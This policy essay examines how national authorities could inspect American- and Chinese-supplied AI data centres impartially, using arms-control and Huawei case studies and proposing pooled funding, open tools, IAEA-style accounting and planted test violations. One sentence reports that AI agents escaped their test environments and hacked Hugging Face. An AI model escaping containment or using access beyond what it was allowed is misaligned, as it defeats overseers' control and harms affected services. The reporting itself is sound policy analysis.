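The change from borrowed staff to UN staff had drawbacks. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, taking much of their knowledge with them. Few people had first-hand experience of making biological or chemical weapons in bulk, and those who did came from a handful of states. When inspections began, UNMOVIC's field teams and its report writers competed for the same experienced people. UNMOVIC also still borrowed some specialized equipment, including ground-penetrating radar. An AI inspectorate would probably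 have a similar problem, because many of the people who understand large training clusters work for the companies it would inspect.

UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for 111 days, from late 2002 until just before the American-led invasion in March 2003. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no undeclared weapons of mass destruction, although the United States insisted Iraq had them. It also credibly refuted American claims about mobile biological laboratories, according to Arms Control Today's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. An American-led survey group then searched the occupied country for more than six times as long without overturning UNMOVIC's conclusions.

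This is good evidence that inspectors can contradict a government that supplies them with intelligence and political support, but weaker evidence that the new contracts were the reason. UNMOVIC also had almost three years to train and better detectors than UNSCOM, and the Iraqi government gave inspectors access because it feared an invasion. Some of the praise comes from interested parties too. UNMOVIC wrote its own list of lessons, and Trevor Findlay, who wrote the *Arms Control Today* article, wanted the UN to keep the organization's skills in a permanent body.

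### The uranium papers from Niger

The IAEA's own inspectors were in Iraq at the same time, and they received documents that could have helped to justify a war because they appeared to show Niger agreeing to sell Iraq uranium. A source had offered the documents to an Italian magazine journalist for 15,000 euros, and the journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. This account comes from a declassified chronology, the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*.

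American agencies were slow to examine the documents. State Department analysts thought by October that they were probably not authentic, but the CIA did not get a copy until early 2003. A Senate committee later criticized the agency for the delay, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*. In the meantime, President George W. Bush told Congress in January 2003 that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa, citing the British government.

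The IAEA had asked the United States for details on January 6. It received the documents in early February, and on March 3 it told American diplomats that they were forgeries. Four days later, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, described the method to the Security Council in a statement titled *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. The inspectors had questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger, which both denied the sale. Iraq also described an official's 1999 visit to Niger that might have started the rumor. The inspectors then obtained letters from several offices of Niger's government and compared their form, format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. Outside experts agreed that the papers were forged.

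The denials alone would have proved little, since both governments would also have denied a real sale. The inspectors established the forgery by comparing the documents with genuine letters, which they could do only because they had the documents in the original language. According to the CIA's chronology, the most telling clues were errors of format and grammar that were lost in translation. If Washington had sent an English summary instead, as governments often do to protect a source, the IAEA might not have been able to detect the forgery.

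France had also told American officials, in November 2002, that it had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. It later emerged that the French had based their first assessment on the same forged documents, so the two governments were not independent sources.

The United States deserves some credit for handing over the papers and warning the IAEA that it could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims. On March 11 the CIA told American policymakers that it did not dispute the IAEA's conclusion (CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003)). The invasion still began nine days later. Even careful inspectors who reject a false claim cannot make governments act on their findings.

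A national authority may well face something similar. Suppose American officials give the imaginary state a list of computing jobs that seems to show a hidden training run at the Chinese-supplied site. The authority could ask for the original files, compare their format with genuine logs from the same site, and check whether the listed jobs would fit into the hours the chips were running. It would need people who could read those logs and a Chinese operator willing to supply them.

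### India's vote on Iran

Inspectors gather facts, but a board of governments often decides whether those facts show a violation. On September 24, 2005, the IAEA's board voted that Iran's past concealment of nuclear work amounted to non-compliance with its obligations. Twenty-two members voted in favor, Venezuela voted against, and twelve abstained, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. India voted in favor, although it had friendly relations with Iran and most of its usual allies in the Non-Aligned Movement abstained.

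Two months earlier, Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, had announced a plan for civilian nuclear cooperation. India had tested nuclear weapons and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the plan could not go ahead until Congress changed American law. At a congressional hearing in early September, Tom Lantos, a senior Democrat, warned that India would face serious consequences if it disregarded American concerns about Iran.

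The pressure became more open before the board's next important vote. In January 2006 David Mulford, the American ambassador in New Delhi, said in an interview that if India did not vote against Iran, the effect on the nuclear deal in Congress would be "devastating". India's foreign ministry rejected any link between the vote and the deal. On February 4 India voted with the majority again, this time to report Iran to the Security Council. A year later Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official at the time of both votes, said publicly that India's votes had been coerced. He had left the government by then, and the American embassy said he was not speaking for it.

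India explained the September vote differently. Its foreign ministry said India had worked with the European sponsors to keep the matter at the IAEA for the time being, which gave diplomacy more time. Singh later told parliament that a nuclear-armed Iran would not be in India's interest, and that some of the secret technology had come from India's neighborhood, meaning Pakistan. These reasons are plausible, since other governments with no nuclear deal to protect voted the same way. The resolution passed 22 to 1 and would have passed without India.

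But India's explanation did not fit the text very well, because India said it opposed declaring Iran non-compliant and then voted for a resolution that did so. Its argument about keeping the matter away from the Security Council also became much weaker in February, when it voted to report Iran to the Council. American pressure probably affected the votes, though nobody outside the Indian government can say whether India would otherwise have abstained.

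The timing fits what studies of aid and votes suggest, that a state is most careful with the party whose next decision it needs. The vote did not change what IAEA inspectors had found in Iran. If an AI inspectorate had a similar board, a recipient state could vote to treat a provider's 3,000 undeclared chips as a clerical error, even if its own inspectors were honest.

### The center that Huawei paid for

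Britain let Huawei supply equipment for its telephone and broadband networks. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation center in Banbury, near Oxford, where staff with British security clearances examined the company's products for weaknesses. Huawei paid for the center and employed its staff.

A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that this amounted to Huawei policing itself. The government left the staff on Huawei's payroll but gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a leading part in choosing the center's senior staff. In 2014 it also set up an oversight board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official. Huawei held the deputy chair and other seats, alongside government departments and telephone companies. The board published a report every year and had the accounting firm Ernst & Young audit whether the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

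The audits were reassuring. In the board's 2018 report, for example, the auditors raised no major concerns and only one minor one, about how promptly the center received information and equipment. An accounting firm can check budgets, hiring and reporting lines, but it is less able to judge whether an engineer has examined a piece of code closely enough. The center's findings are better evidence of how closely its engineers examined the code.

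In March 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, and said the company had made no material progress on the problems in the previous year's report. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. In the software for one type of mobile base station, the center had found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. With so many copies, a company can easily fix a security flaw in one and leave it in another. The center had also struggled to confirm that the code it examined was the code running in British networks. The board did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. Huawei accepted the criticism and said it would spend $2 billion to improve its engineering.

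Huawei had good reason to keep paying for a center that criticized it, because the government could otherwise have shut it out of the British market. The government did so anyway in July 2020, when it banned purchases of new Huawei equipment for 5G networks from the end of that year and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Its stated reason was that new American restrictions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, which would make its products much harder to assess. A Huawei executive might reasonably conclude that funding ten years of scrutiny had not protected the company's place in the market.

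The center checked only one supplier, Huawei, so it was not impartial in the sense that matters for an AI agreement. British networks also used equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, and neither company had a similar center. The reports show that Huawei's software was poor, but not whether its competitors' software was better. The center was independent enough to criticize the company that paid for it, but it created the kind of capability gap that would leave only one AI provider's faults on record.

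### Payment, control and rechecking

The table sets the cases side by side, with UNSCOM and UNMOVIC in separate rows.

| Case | Who paid | Who controlled the staff | Who could recheck | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | Iraq, for most of the cash; governments, for staff and equipment | UNSCOM, but their own governments employed them | UNMOVIC, years later | UNSCOM, through the Security Council |
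| UNMOVIC | Iraq, through a UN account | The UN | The American-led survey group, after the invasion | UNMOVIC, through the Security Council |
| Niger documents | The IAEA's member states | The IAEA | Outside experts, and governments with copies | The IAEA |
| India's votes | India, which wanted a nuclear deal | The Indian government | Nobody, since a vote is a judgment | The IAEA's board |
| Huawei center | Huawei | Huawei employed them; GCHQ helped choose the senior ones | GCHQ | A board with a government chair |

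Payment alone explains little about whether inspections were biased. Iraq paid for UNMOVIC and Huawei paid for its center, but neither got lenient treatment, because someone else firmly controlled appointments and publication. Iraqi money also covered UNSCOM's cash costs, but UNSCOM's trouble came from the staff and equipment it received for free. A national authority that worried only about grants to its budget could overlook a free monitoring system that did more damage than the grants.

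Rechecking mattered in every case that involved a technical finding. The IAEA detected the forgery because it could compare the papers with real ones, and GCHQ knew enough about Huawei's equipment to notice if the center had become too lenient. UNSCOM, however, could not tell what was inside its own camera system. India's votes had no equivalent check, which is one reason people still argue about them.

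Like UNSCOM, a small recipient state would depend on other people's tools and experts. But Iraq was UNSCOM's adversary, while the recipient state would be inspecting companies that it had invited in and hoped to keep. The IAEA's handling of the Niger documents is a better model for an international inspectorate than for a national authority with a few dozen employees, which may have no forensic experts and may get no reply to its inquiries from Beijing or Washington.

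India's position was closest to that of a minister who depends on a provider's next decision. But India was a nuclear power with more than a billion people, and Washington wanted it as a partner. If the pressure worked on India, it would presumably work better on a small state like Namibia, unless the provider cared too little about that state's report to apply any.

The Huawei center looks closest to a check on foreign-supplied digital equipment, but of the countries involved, Britain least resembles a developing state. It had its own signals intelligence agency, a market that Huawei badly wanted, and other suppliers to turn to. Papua New Guinea had a Huawei data center but no such agency, so a contractor hired by Australia reviewed the data center.

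## What could keep checks impartial when the help is not?

Most recipient states could not supervise a foreign supplier as closely as Britain supervised Huawei, so they would need safeguards that outsiders pay for or run. The table lists six, each of which deals with only part of the problem. Several would barely reduce the minister's fear of losing help.

| Safeguard | Channel of bias it mainly closes | Cost to a poor state | How it could fail |
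|---|---|---|---|
| Help paid through a common fund | Fear of losing the authority's budget | More paperwork, slower help | A big donor leaves, or earmarks its money |
| Joint teams from both rivals | Training and tools that cover one provider | Hosting two foreign teams | Each side can block the other's findings |
| Inspectors assigned at random | Officials who favor or know one company | Travel, and staff from abroad | One provider trained everyone in the pool |
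| Tools both sides can examine | Equipment that reports to its maker | Staff to run and update them | The version in use differs from the one examined |
| Public records of funding | None directly, but they show where to look | Very little | They omit loaned staff and pending licenses |
| Independent measurement | Control of logs, and findings that ministers hide | Small, if the inspectorate pays | Nobody measures an undeclared site |

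### Paying through a common fund

Pooling aid makes it hard for a donor to punish one state without punishing the rest. Suppose the national authority in the imaginary state costs $1.5 million a year, and half of that comes directly from the United States. If the authority reports an American company, the United States can halve its budget. Suppose instead that the money comes from a fund that supports 40 authorities, and the United States provides 30 percent of the fund. The United States can still withdraw, but then all 40 authorities lose 30 percent of their budgets, including those that reported only Chinese companies.

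The fund would do much less for the minister, who also needs chips and loans. In the earlier reporting model, if the authority's budget is 5 of the 100 the government would lose to retaliation, a common fund cuts the expected loss from reporting a violation from 30 to 28.5, which is still more than the 12 the government expects to lose by hiding it. The fund would work better if inspectors had to send each finding to the inspectorate and the minister at the same time.

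The United Nations has proposed a fund of this kind for AI capacity-building, though not for inspections. Its *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. The fund would help the countries with the least AI acquire a minimum of skills, data, models and computing power, and write a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

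A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide the fund, and independent technical panels would assess its investments. If the fund divided its money equally among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. At $40,000 a chip, even the larger sum would buy only about 800 chips, so the fund could not replace the companies behind a 5,000-chip site. But the smaller sum would pay for the imaginary state's authority for seven years.

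Some of the money might come from companies that the authority inspects. Under one option in the UN proposal, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, they would need $2 trillion in transactions to raise $1 billion. The proposal would also allow grants that depend on results, like those of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. If an inspection authority received such a grant, rewarding completed inspections rather than a clean record would avoid giving officials a reason to find nothing.

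So far the fund is only a plan. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July Guterres was still promising to present recommendations soon, as The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported. More than 20 countries, including China, had by then nominated centers for a related UN network on AI capacity-building. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, list the fund and the network among the initiatives that the next Secretary-General will have to build on. (The UN's own tracker, United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, marks its task on AI financing as completed, but the task was to submit options rather than to raise money.)

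### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two other bodies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it, but neither has the power to inspect.

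The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Their term runs until February 2029. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. The panel estimated in its preliminary report in July that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the panel's evidence.

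The panel could help an inspectorate by judging which methods of verification work, a question on which neither provider is a neutral adviser. There is also a small sign that the panel will describe embarrassing events. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September the panel set out how AI agents built by OpenAI, an American company, had escaped their test environments and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. It would be more reassuring if the panel also described a Chinese company's failure in the same way.

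The dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and was open to all 193 UN members. Tanner and colleagues note that governments put capacity-building first in the consultations beforehand, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, but it has no mandate to meet after that. An older UN trust fund planned to support both the panel and the dialogue in 2026, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

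### What Washington and Beijing think of them

The United States opposed the panel and asked for a recorded vote on its members. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that China, Russia and many American allies voted in favor.

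A week later the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The United States did send a White House adviser to the Geneva dialogue. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios told the Security Council in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position.

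American opposition to global AI standards has limits. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the administration saw possible benefits in working with other countries on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But Helberg was talking about allies, and in early 2026 the United States left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which works on cyber capacity-building.

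Chinese support for the UN does not make a UN fund look neutral to the United States. Basu argues that Beijing backs the UN partly because it increasingly believes it can control the UN. If China gave most of the money and the United States gave none, the fund would be hard to distinguish from Chinese aid. The fund's rules could prevent this by capping each donor's share at, say, a quarter. But then a $1 billion fund could take no more than $250 million from China, and if the United States gave nothing, other donors would have to provide $750 million.

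### Joint teams and random assignment

A state could also accept help from both powers and have American and Chinese inspectors work together. Each inspector would know the systems of their own country's company and would have a reason to expose what the other might prefer to ignore.

Whether this worked would depend on who could file a report. Suppose each inspector reports 40 percent of violations at their own country's sites, where they find more but also hide more, and 36 percent at the rival's. If either inspector can file a report alone, and they work independently, the team reports about 62 percent of violations at both countries' sites. If both must sign, it reports about 14 percent at both, which is just as impartial but not much use.

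Governments often prefer to require consent, so a state would have to insist that each inspector have the right to report alone. Even then, the two inspectors might make a deal in which each overlooks a violation if the other does the same. Companies would also object to a rival government's employee reading their logs, and UNSCOM's history makes that worry reasonable. The team could reduce the risk by working on machines that stayed inside the data center and letting only agreed results leave.

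Random assignment makes it harder for a minister or company to get a friendly inspector. It was part of the reforms that made auditors more honest in Gujarat, where the researchers had hundreds of plants and many audit firms to work with. The imaginary state has two large sites and perhaps three officials who can read a log, so assigning them at random would change little. Several states could share a pool of inspectors, but they would have to pay for travel and trust one another's officials with commercial secrets.

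A random draw also keeps whatever bias the pool already has. If one company trained every inspector, the capability gap stays the same whoever is drawn. The state's right to refuse inspectors can also bias the draw. Suppose half of a large pool is strict and half is lenient, so a single draw has a 50 percent chance of picking a strict inspector. If the state may reject two names and rejects every strict one it can, that chance falls to 12.5 percent, because all three draws would have to be strict.

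### Tools both sides can examine

Monitoring software would arouse less suspicion if American, Chinese and local engineers could all read its code. They could check that it sent no data to its maker and that it worked on both American Nvidia chips and Chinese Ascend chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe how to extend this idea to tests of a model. Some chips have a protected area that can be set to run only code both sides have approved. The owner could load the model there, and the tester could run the agreed tests without seeing its parameters. Scher and Thiergart warn, however, that the protected areas on existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. They also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might examine sensitive material and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a job was a forbidden training run, though this depends on favorable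 developments in AI.

Inspectors who read the code would also need to confirm that the same code is in use. Huawei's center in Britain struggled to do this for British networks, and an inspectorate would face the same difficulty after every update. A poor state could use free software but would still need engineers to install it and notice when it stopped working. If those engineers all came from one provider, the state would again depend on a single provider.

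In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organizations around the world to share resources for evaluating models, according to Tanner and colleagues. American companies could reasonably hesitate to use tests coordinated by a Chinese institute, as Chinese companies would with an American one. A tool that both sides helped to write would probably be more acceptable than one that either side wrote alone and opened to others later.

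### Public records of who paid

Publishing who funded the authority costs almost nothing and helps the inspectorate decide where to recheck, though it does not stop a provider from applying pressure. If the record showed that a Chinese bank was due to decide on a power grid loan in March, inspectors from abroad could visit the Chinese-supplied site in February.

A conventional list of grants would omit a loan that is still being negotiated. It would also omit seconded staff and free equipment, which did more damage to UNSCOM than money did. A useful record would therefore include gifts in kind, the employers of any seconded staff, and pending applications for loans or chip licenses. Some of this information is commercially secret, and a government negotiating a loan may not want its other lenders to know.

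The proposed Global Fund for AI would publish its contributions and decisions but report its finances in aggregate. Readers would know, for example, that a donor had given $100 million, but perhaps not what an authority had bought with its share.

### The nuclear rule: use the state's records, then check them

The best model for independent measurement comes from nuclear inspections. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for inspection agreements with states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Each state must keep accounts of its nuclear material. The IAEA must make full use of these accounts and avoid needlessly repeating the state's work, but it must also verify the state's findings, partly through "independent measurements and observations".

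A state might record that a store holds 500 kilograms of uranium. IAEA inspectors weigh or sample some of the material rather than rebuild the whole set of accounts, then compare the results with the records and look for differences too large to be measurement error. They must then state how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, and how accurate that figure is.

An AI inspectorate could do the same with chip-hours. It might report that 8 million were unaccounted for at each of two sites, give or take 1 million at the American-supplied site and 6 million at the Chinese-supplied one. The wider margin would show that the authority's records of the Chinese-supplied site are worse. The inspectorate would learn about the capability gap without having to accuse anyone of favoritism, and it could spend more of its own time at the Chinese-supplied site.

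The IAEA's rules also deal with states that obstruct inspectors. Its board can act if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted, so the agency does not have to prove that a state has built a bomb. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that delayed handing over its logs for months could not expect to benefit from the lack of evidence. The host government would have a reason to demand the logs, since it would be answerable for the missing evidence.

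The cost to a poor state could be modest. Under INFCIRC/153, an IAEA member pays for its own duties, but the agency pays for any additional measurements its inspectors request and for extraordinary expenses it has agreed to in advance. The state would still have to run an accounting system that the inspectorate could use, and money from a common fund would help most with that.

Some of the nuclear rules would fit AI less well. A state can object to individual inspectors, which protects it from spies but also allows the kind of selection described above. The IAEA's board can take up repeated refusals. The agency must also keep almost everything it learns confidential, and under the same rule the public could not compare how an AI inspectorate treated two companies. Inspectors can still weigh uranium a month later, but a chip keeps no lasting trace of the jobs it has finished, so an AI inspectorate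 would need cameras or tamper-resistant records running all the time.

The rule failed badly on undeclared activity. Until the early 1990s the IAEA concentrated on material that states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program while it had an inspection agreement in force. The IAEA says its board approved a model additional agreement in 1997 to strengthen the search for undeclared activity. If the imaginary state had a third data center that nobody had declared, the inspectorate could measure the other two perfectly and still miss it. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording it in a registry and randomly auditing who holds the chips. That would help expose a missing shipment, provided Huawei registered its Ascend chips too.

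Independent measurement does the most to change the minister's decision, because it raises the chance of being caught. In the reporting model, that chance has to exceed 0.5 before the government prefers to report. If the government lost twice as much by being caught, 0.25 would be enough, so an inspectorate that could make only a few visits might rely more on heavy penalties. But the agreement's members would have to impose those penalties, and they might not want to punish a friendly government.

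### Planting test violations

None of these safeguards would show whether checks were impartial. The inspectorate could test this by planting matched violations at both providers' sites and seeing which ones the national authority reported. For example, it might arrange for each company to leave 200 chips off its declaration, in rooms that were equally easy to reach. A few people at each company would know about the test, but nobody in the host government would.

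The inspectorate would record the test's details in advance and seal them, so that a company caught with hidden chips could not later pretend they were part of a test. After a fixed period, it would reveal the test and ask whether the inspectors had found the chips and, if so, what had happened to the finding. The answers would show whether the inspectors lacked the ability to find the chips or a minister had shown favoritism, which final reports alone cannot show.

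Chance makes small tests unreliable. Suppose an authority would report 60 percent of violations at one provider's sites and 40 percent at the other's. The inspectorate would need about 95 test violations for each provider to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, if it accepts a 5 percent chance of seeing one where none exists. One small state could not supply that many, so the inspectorate would have to pool results from several.

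| True reporting rates | Test violations needed for each provider |
|---|---|
| 86% and 35%, as in Gujarat's two systems | About a dozen |
| 60% and 40% | About 95 |
| 55% and 45% | About 390 |

Tests could therefore expose severe favoritism fairly quickly, but would struggle to detect the small average effect that research on aid and UN votes suggests. There are also few places to run them, since Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese data center operators in only five countries. The inspectorate would need 19 years to collect 95 matched pairs if it ran one a year in each country, or almost five years if it ran four.

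Pooling can also hide bias, because opposite biases cancel out. If half the states favor American companies by 60 to 40 and the other half favor Chinese companies by the same margin, the pooled rates are 50 percent for both. The inspectorate could avoid this by deciding beforehand which provider each state most needed to please. It would then compare reports on that provider with reports on its rival, whether that provider was American or Chinese.

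Planted violations would also discourage real bias, since a minister who hides one is certain to be caught. Suppose a quarter of findings are such tests and the minister cannot tell which. Reporting a test provokes no retaliation, so in the reporting model the government's average loss from reporting falls from 30 to 22.5. Hiding a test leads to a loss of 60, so the average loss from hiding rises from 12 to 24, and the government does better to report everything. If real violations are rare, a few tests a year might be enough to make up a quarter of findings.

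The tests depend on the companies keeping them secret, because a company could warn a friendly official and so appear to be treated more strictly than it really is. The inspectorate also could not plant a real forbidden training run. It could plant false log entries that seemed to describe one, but an experienced minister might guess that such a dramatic finding was a test and report it for that reason. The results would therefore be least reliable for major violations, where a provider would press hardest.

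### Would the rivals pay for it?

The United States and China each offer AI help partly to gain influence or customers, and money given through a common fund brings them less of either. On present evidence, neither looks likely to pay for inspectors it cannot influence.

The American and Chinese governments would each gain if states honestly checked the other's sites. Suppose each government values honest checks on its rival at 10, loses 6 from the embarrassment and expense of honest checks on its own companies, and pays 1 as its share of the inspectorate's bill. Each then gains 3 if both pay. Each would gain more if states checked only its rival, and would lose heavily if they checked only its own companies, so neither will want to pay first. Each could instead pledge money that the fund may spend only once the other has matched it.

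This works only if neither government plans to cheat on a large scale. A government that does might lose 15 rather than 6 from honest checks at its own sites, and it would refuse. Refusal would then suggest planned cheating, but only weakly in the American case, because the current administration refuses many international arrangements for other reasons.

The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September is a small step in this direction, but it requires little of them, and each side decides what to disclose. Either government would be making a much larger commitment if it paid inspectors to search its own companies' data centers.

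Nuclear history is also only somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the height of their rivalry. But the inspections under INFCIRC/153 are for states without nuclear weapons, so the superpowers were mostly agreeing to have other countries checked. An AI agreement would subject American and Chinese companies to checks, even if the checks took place in Kenya or Brazil.

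Washington might prefer a fund outside the UN, because it says it objects to global governance but is willing to deal with Beijing directly. The two powers could set up a joint fund under a bilateral agreement and invite host states to join. Developing countries would have less say over inspections on their soil, and many would resent that. At the UN in February, Uruguay spoke for a large bloc of developing countries that wants AI governance to include them fairly.

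Other governments could also start without the United States or China. If 20 of the 117 that voted for the scientific panel each gave $2 million a year, they could pay for 26 authorities the size of the imaginary state's. But the inspectorate would also need Nvidia's and Huawei's shipping records, which these governments could not supply.
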